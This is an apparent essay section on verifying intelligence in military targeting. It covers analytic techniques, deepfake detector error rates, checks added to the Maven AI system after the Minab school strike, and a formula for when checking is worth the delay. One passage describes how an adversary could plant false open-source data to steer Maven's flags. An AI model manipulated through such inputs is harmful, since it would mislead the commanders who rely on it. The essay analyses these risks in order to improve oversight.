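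Structured analytic techniques are meant to improve analysts' beliefs. In the best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, analysts list several explanations, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and look for evidence against each one. An analyst who had used it on Curveball's claims might have listed fabrication as an explanation and noticed that it best fitted the wall across his trailers' supposed route.

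The technique's measured benefit is doubtful. In 2018 the psychologist David Mandel and colleagues reported an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, some of whom had just learned the technique. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate. A 2016 RAND review found that reports written with structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, but its sample was small and it did not establish that the reports' conclusions were more often right.

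Mandel's team got a much larger improvement by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61 percent. It requires several people to judge the same question separately, and averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person. If all of them have read the same forged file, their average will be wrong too.

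### What a deepfake detector's flag is worth

A detector helps only with fabricated media, and its results are easy to misread. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 videos, 20 of them fake, and its detector catches 90 percent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine videos. It will flag 18 of the 20 fakes and 49 of the 980 genuine videos. Only 18 of the 67 flagged videos, about 27 percent, are fake, so a flagged video is more likely to be genuine.

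The detector is still useful for sorting. If a specialist needs half an hour per video, checking the 67 flagged videos takes about 34 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. Two of the 933 videos the detector clears are fake, so the chance that a video is fake falls from 2 percent before screening to about 0.2 percent once it has been cleared.

These figures change with the circumstances, even if the software stays the same.

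| Among 1,000 videos | Videos flagged | Flags that are right | Fakes cleared | Cleared videos that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fakes, detector catches 90% | 67 | 27% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 200 fakes, detector catches 90% | 220 | 82% | 20 | 2.6% |
| 20 fakes from a new generator, detector catches 50% | 59 | 17% | 10 | 1.1% |

In a crisis an enemy may flood the agency with fakes, as in the middle row. A flagged item is then much more likely to be fake than it was the week before, but a cleared item is also more likely to be fake. The bottom row is a realistic worry, given how poorly leading detectors did in CSIRO's tests.

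A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Both detectors would then flag about 16 of the 20 fakes and only two or three genuine videos, so about 87 percent of the videos they both flag would be fake. If the developers trained both on the same collection of videos, the second would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A second detector also doesn't help a team that already doubts its first and sends the video on anyway, as the players with FakeFinder did.

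### Asking AI to check

Centcom and Palantir responded to the Minab strike partly by giving AI more checking to do. The Yeshiva World, summarising a Bloomberg report, writes that they and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Besides rechecking the intelligence behind a target, Maven can now help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Humans still decide whether to strike.

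Shortly after the strike, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers can. A simple internet search might have prevented the strike, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The military also had software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. But staff normally requested that comparison only if a human reviewer had already noticed something odd in the last day or two before a strike, and reviewers who believed the old label had little reason to request it.

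Running the comparison on every target would remove that dependence on a hunch. Software can also examine the thousandth record as thoroughly as the first. People could not check by hand all the text that Maven handles.

The main objection is that the checker may share the error. If it compares the entry for a building with six documents that all took their description from the same database, they will agree even if the description is wrong. A language model that misread a cargo manifest while drafting a report may misread it again while checking. Open-source material helps with the problem of a shared source because it comes from other sources, but an enemy can manipulate it. Iran could add a fictitious school to an online map of a missile base to try to make Maven flag the target. A flag should therefore prompt someone to look at the site rather than automatically remove the site from the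 target list.

Maven also can't correct the official databases. If it flags a site and nobody updates the entry, the warning could be lost, much as the analyst's 2019 note was. Maven's warning is more likely to be seen, though, because commanders use Maven when they approve strikes.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis warned that AI can speed up that error if it only copies existing military tasks, and that militaries can't tell whether their tools help unless somebody assesses the results. Feldstein added that a design flaw can do outsized damage when one system handles so much of the work.

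There is little evidence about how well the checks work. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose. Harm can rise for other reasons, such as a more intense campaign, and that technology helped with targeting rather than checking other people's targets. The only public evidence on the new checks is one anonymous source's remark that they have caught some anomalies. Centcom could test them by planting 50 entries that it knows to be wrong among 1,000 sound ones and counting how many of each Maven flags.

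Until someone publishes such a test, it is sensible to let the software stop a target but never approve one. A flag would send the file to a person, and staff would still vet the targets the software didn't flag. If the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of 1,000 sound targets, staff would have to resolve 50 false alarms, probably in the last days before a campaign. Staff may also check less themselves if they know Maven is checking, as some apparently did when they only assumed it was.

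### Practising on false reports

Exercises address failures that no software covers, such as not knowing who should phone the armed unit when a briefing turns out to be false. They also give staff feedback on their mistakes, which ordinary work seldom does. There is little evidence that practice makes people better at catching AI errors, since even the West Point study could not show that training explained the cadets' results.

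One promising method is to test people during their normal work. Airport security services do this with software that occasionally projects an image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. An intelligence agency could likewise add a few false summaries to an analyst's daily pile. The agency could then measure how many its analysts catch, and the analysts would have a reason to stay alert even if their chatbot were nearly always right.

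The NORAD alarm shows the danger of planting false summaries as a test, because the false attack was training material that had entered a live system. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate facility. An agency that plants false summaries needs a reliable way to withdraw each one before anyone outside the test can act on it, and probably shouldn't plant any during a crisis.

### When waiting is more dangerous

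Every check takes time, and sometimes the delay matters more than the error. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, argues that an army needs to decide faster than its enemy because the side that acts effectively first has the advantage on a battlefield full of sensors and powerful weapons. Gallitelli also warns against relying too heavily on what AI produces.

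A simple comparison shows when a check is worth the wait. Let p be the chance that the report is false, c the chance that the check would expose it, H the harm of acting on a false report and L the loss from acting late on a true one. Checking is worthwhile if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × L

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a target report is false, a check would catch 80 percent of false reports, and a wrong strike does 100 units of harm. The check would prevent 4 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile unless delaying a strike on a real target would do more than about 4.2 units of harm. A building can't move, so waiting a day to strike it may do almost no harm. If a ship's radar shows a missile two minutes away, waiting could kill the whole crew.

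Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, made a similar distinction in remarks reported in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Blank said that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. Planners did hurry for a reason in February, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on their list. That justifies haste for boats and missile launchers, which can move or fire, but much less for a building. By July, according to O'Connor, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, so the campaign could probably have spared a few days for the fixed sites.

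Institutions can also reduce the conflict between speed and checking by taking a step they can reverse while they check. In 1979, fighters took off while officers checked the sensors, and the fighters could land again. The railway controllers at Lancaster stopped trains before knowing whether the bridge was damaged.

When no such step exists, someone has to decide whether to skip the check. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The Minab case supports their concern, because senior commanders overrode the warnings about old records. A commander who has promised 1,000 strikes in a day has a strong incentive to trust the records.

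A better rule would split the decision between the commander and analysts outside the strike planning. The analysts would decide whether the evidence is current, since they have no deadline to meet. The commander would judge how much harm waiting could do, and could override the analysts only when delay would put people in immediate danger, giving a written reason for later review. The drawback is that analysts who are blamed only for wrong strikes, and not for missed ones, will become too cautious. Reviewers would therefore have to count the true warnings that arrived too late as well as the errors the analysts stopped.

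Somebody also has to decide what happens after a check fails. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Halting a whole campaign would give the enemy time to recover, which is a serious drawback. A narrower rule could suspend only the strikes that rely on the same kind of evidence. After Minab, Centcom could have suspended strikes on every fixed target whose record was as old as the school's until an analyst had checked a recent image of it.
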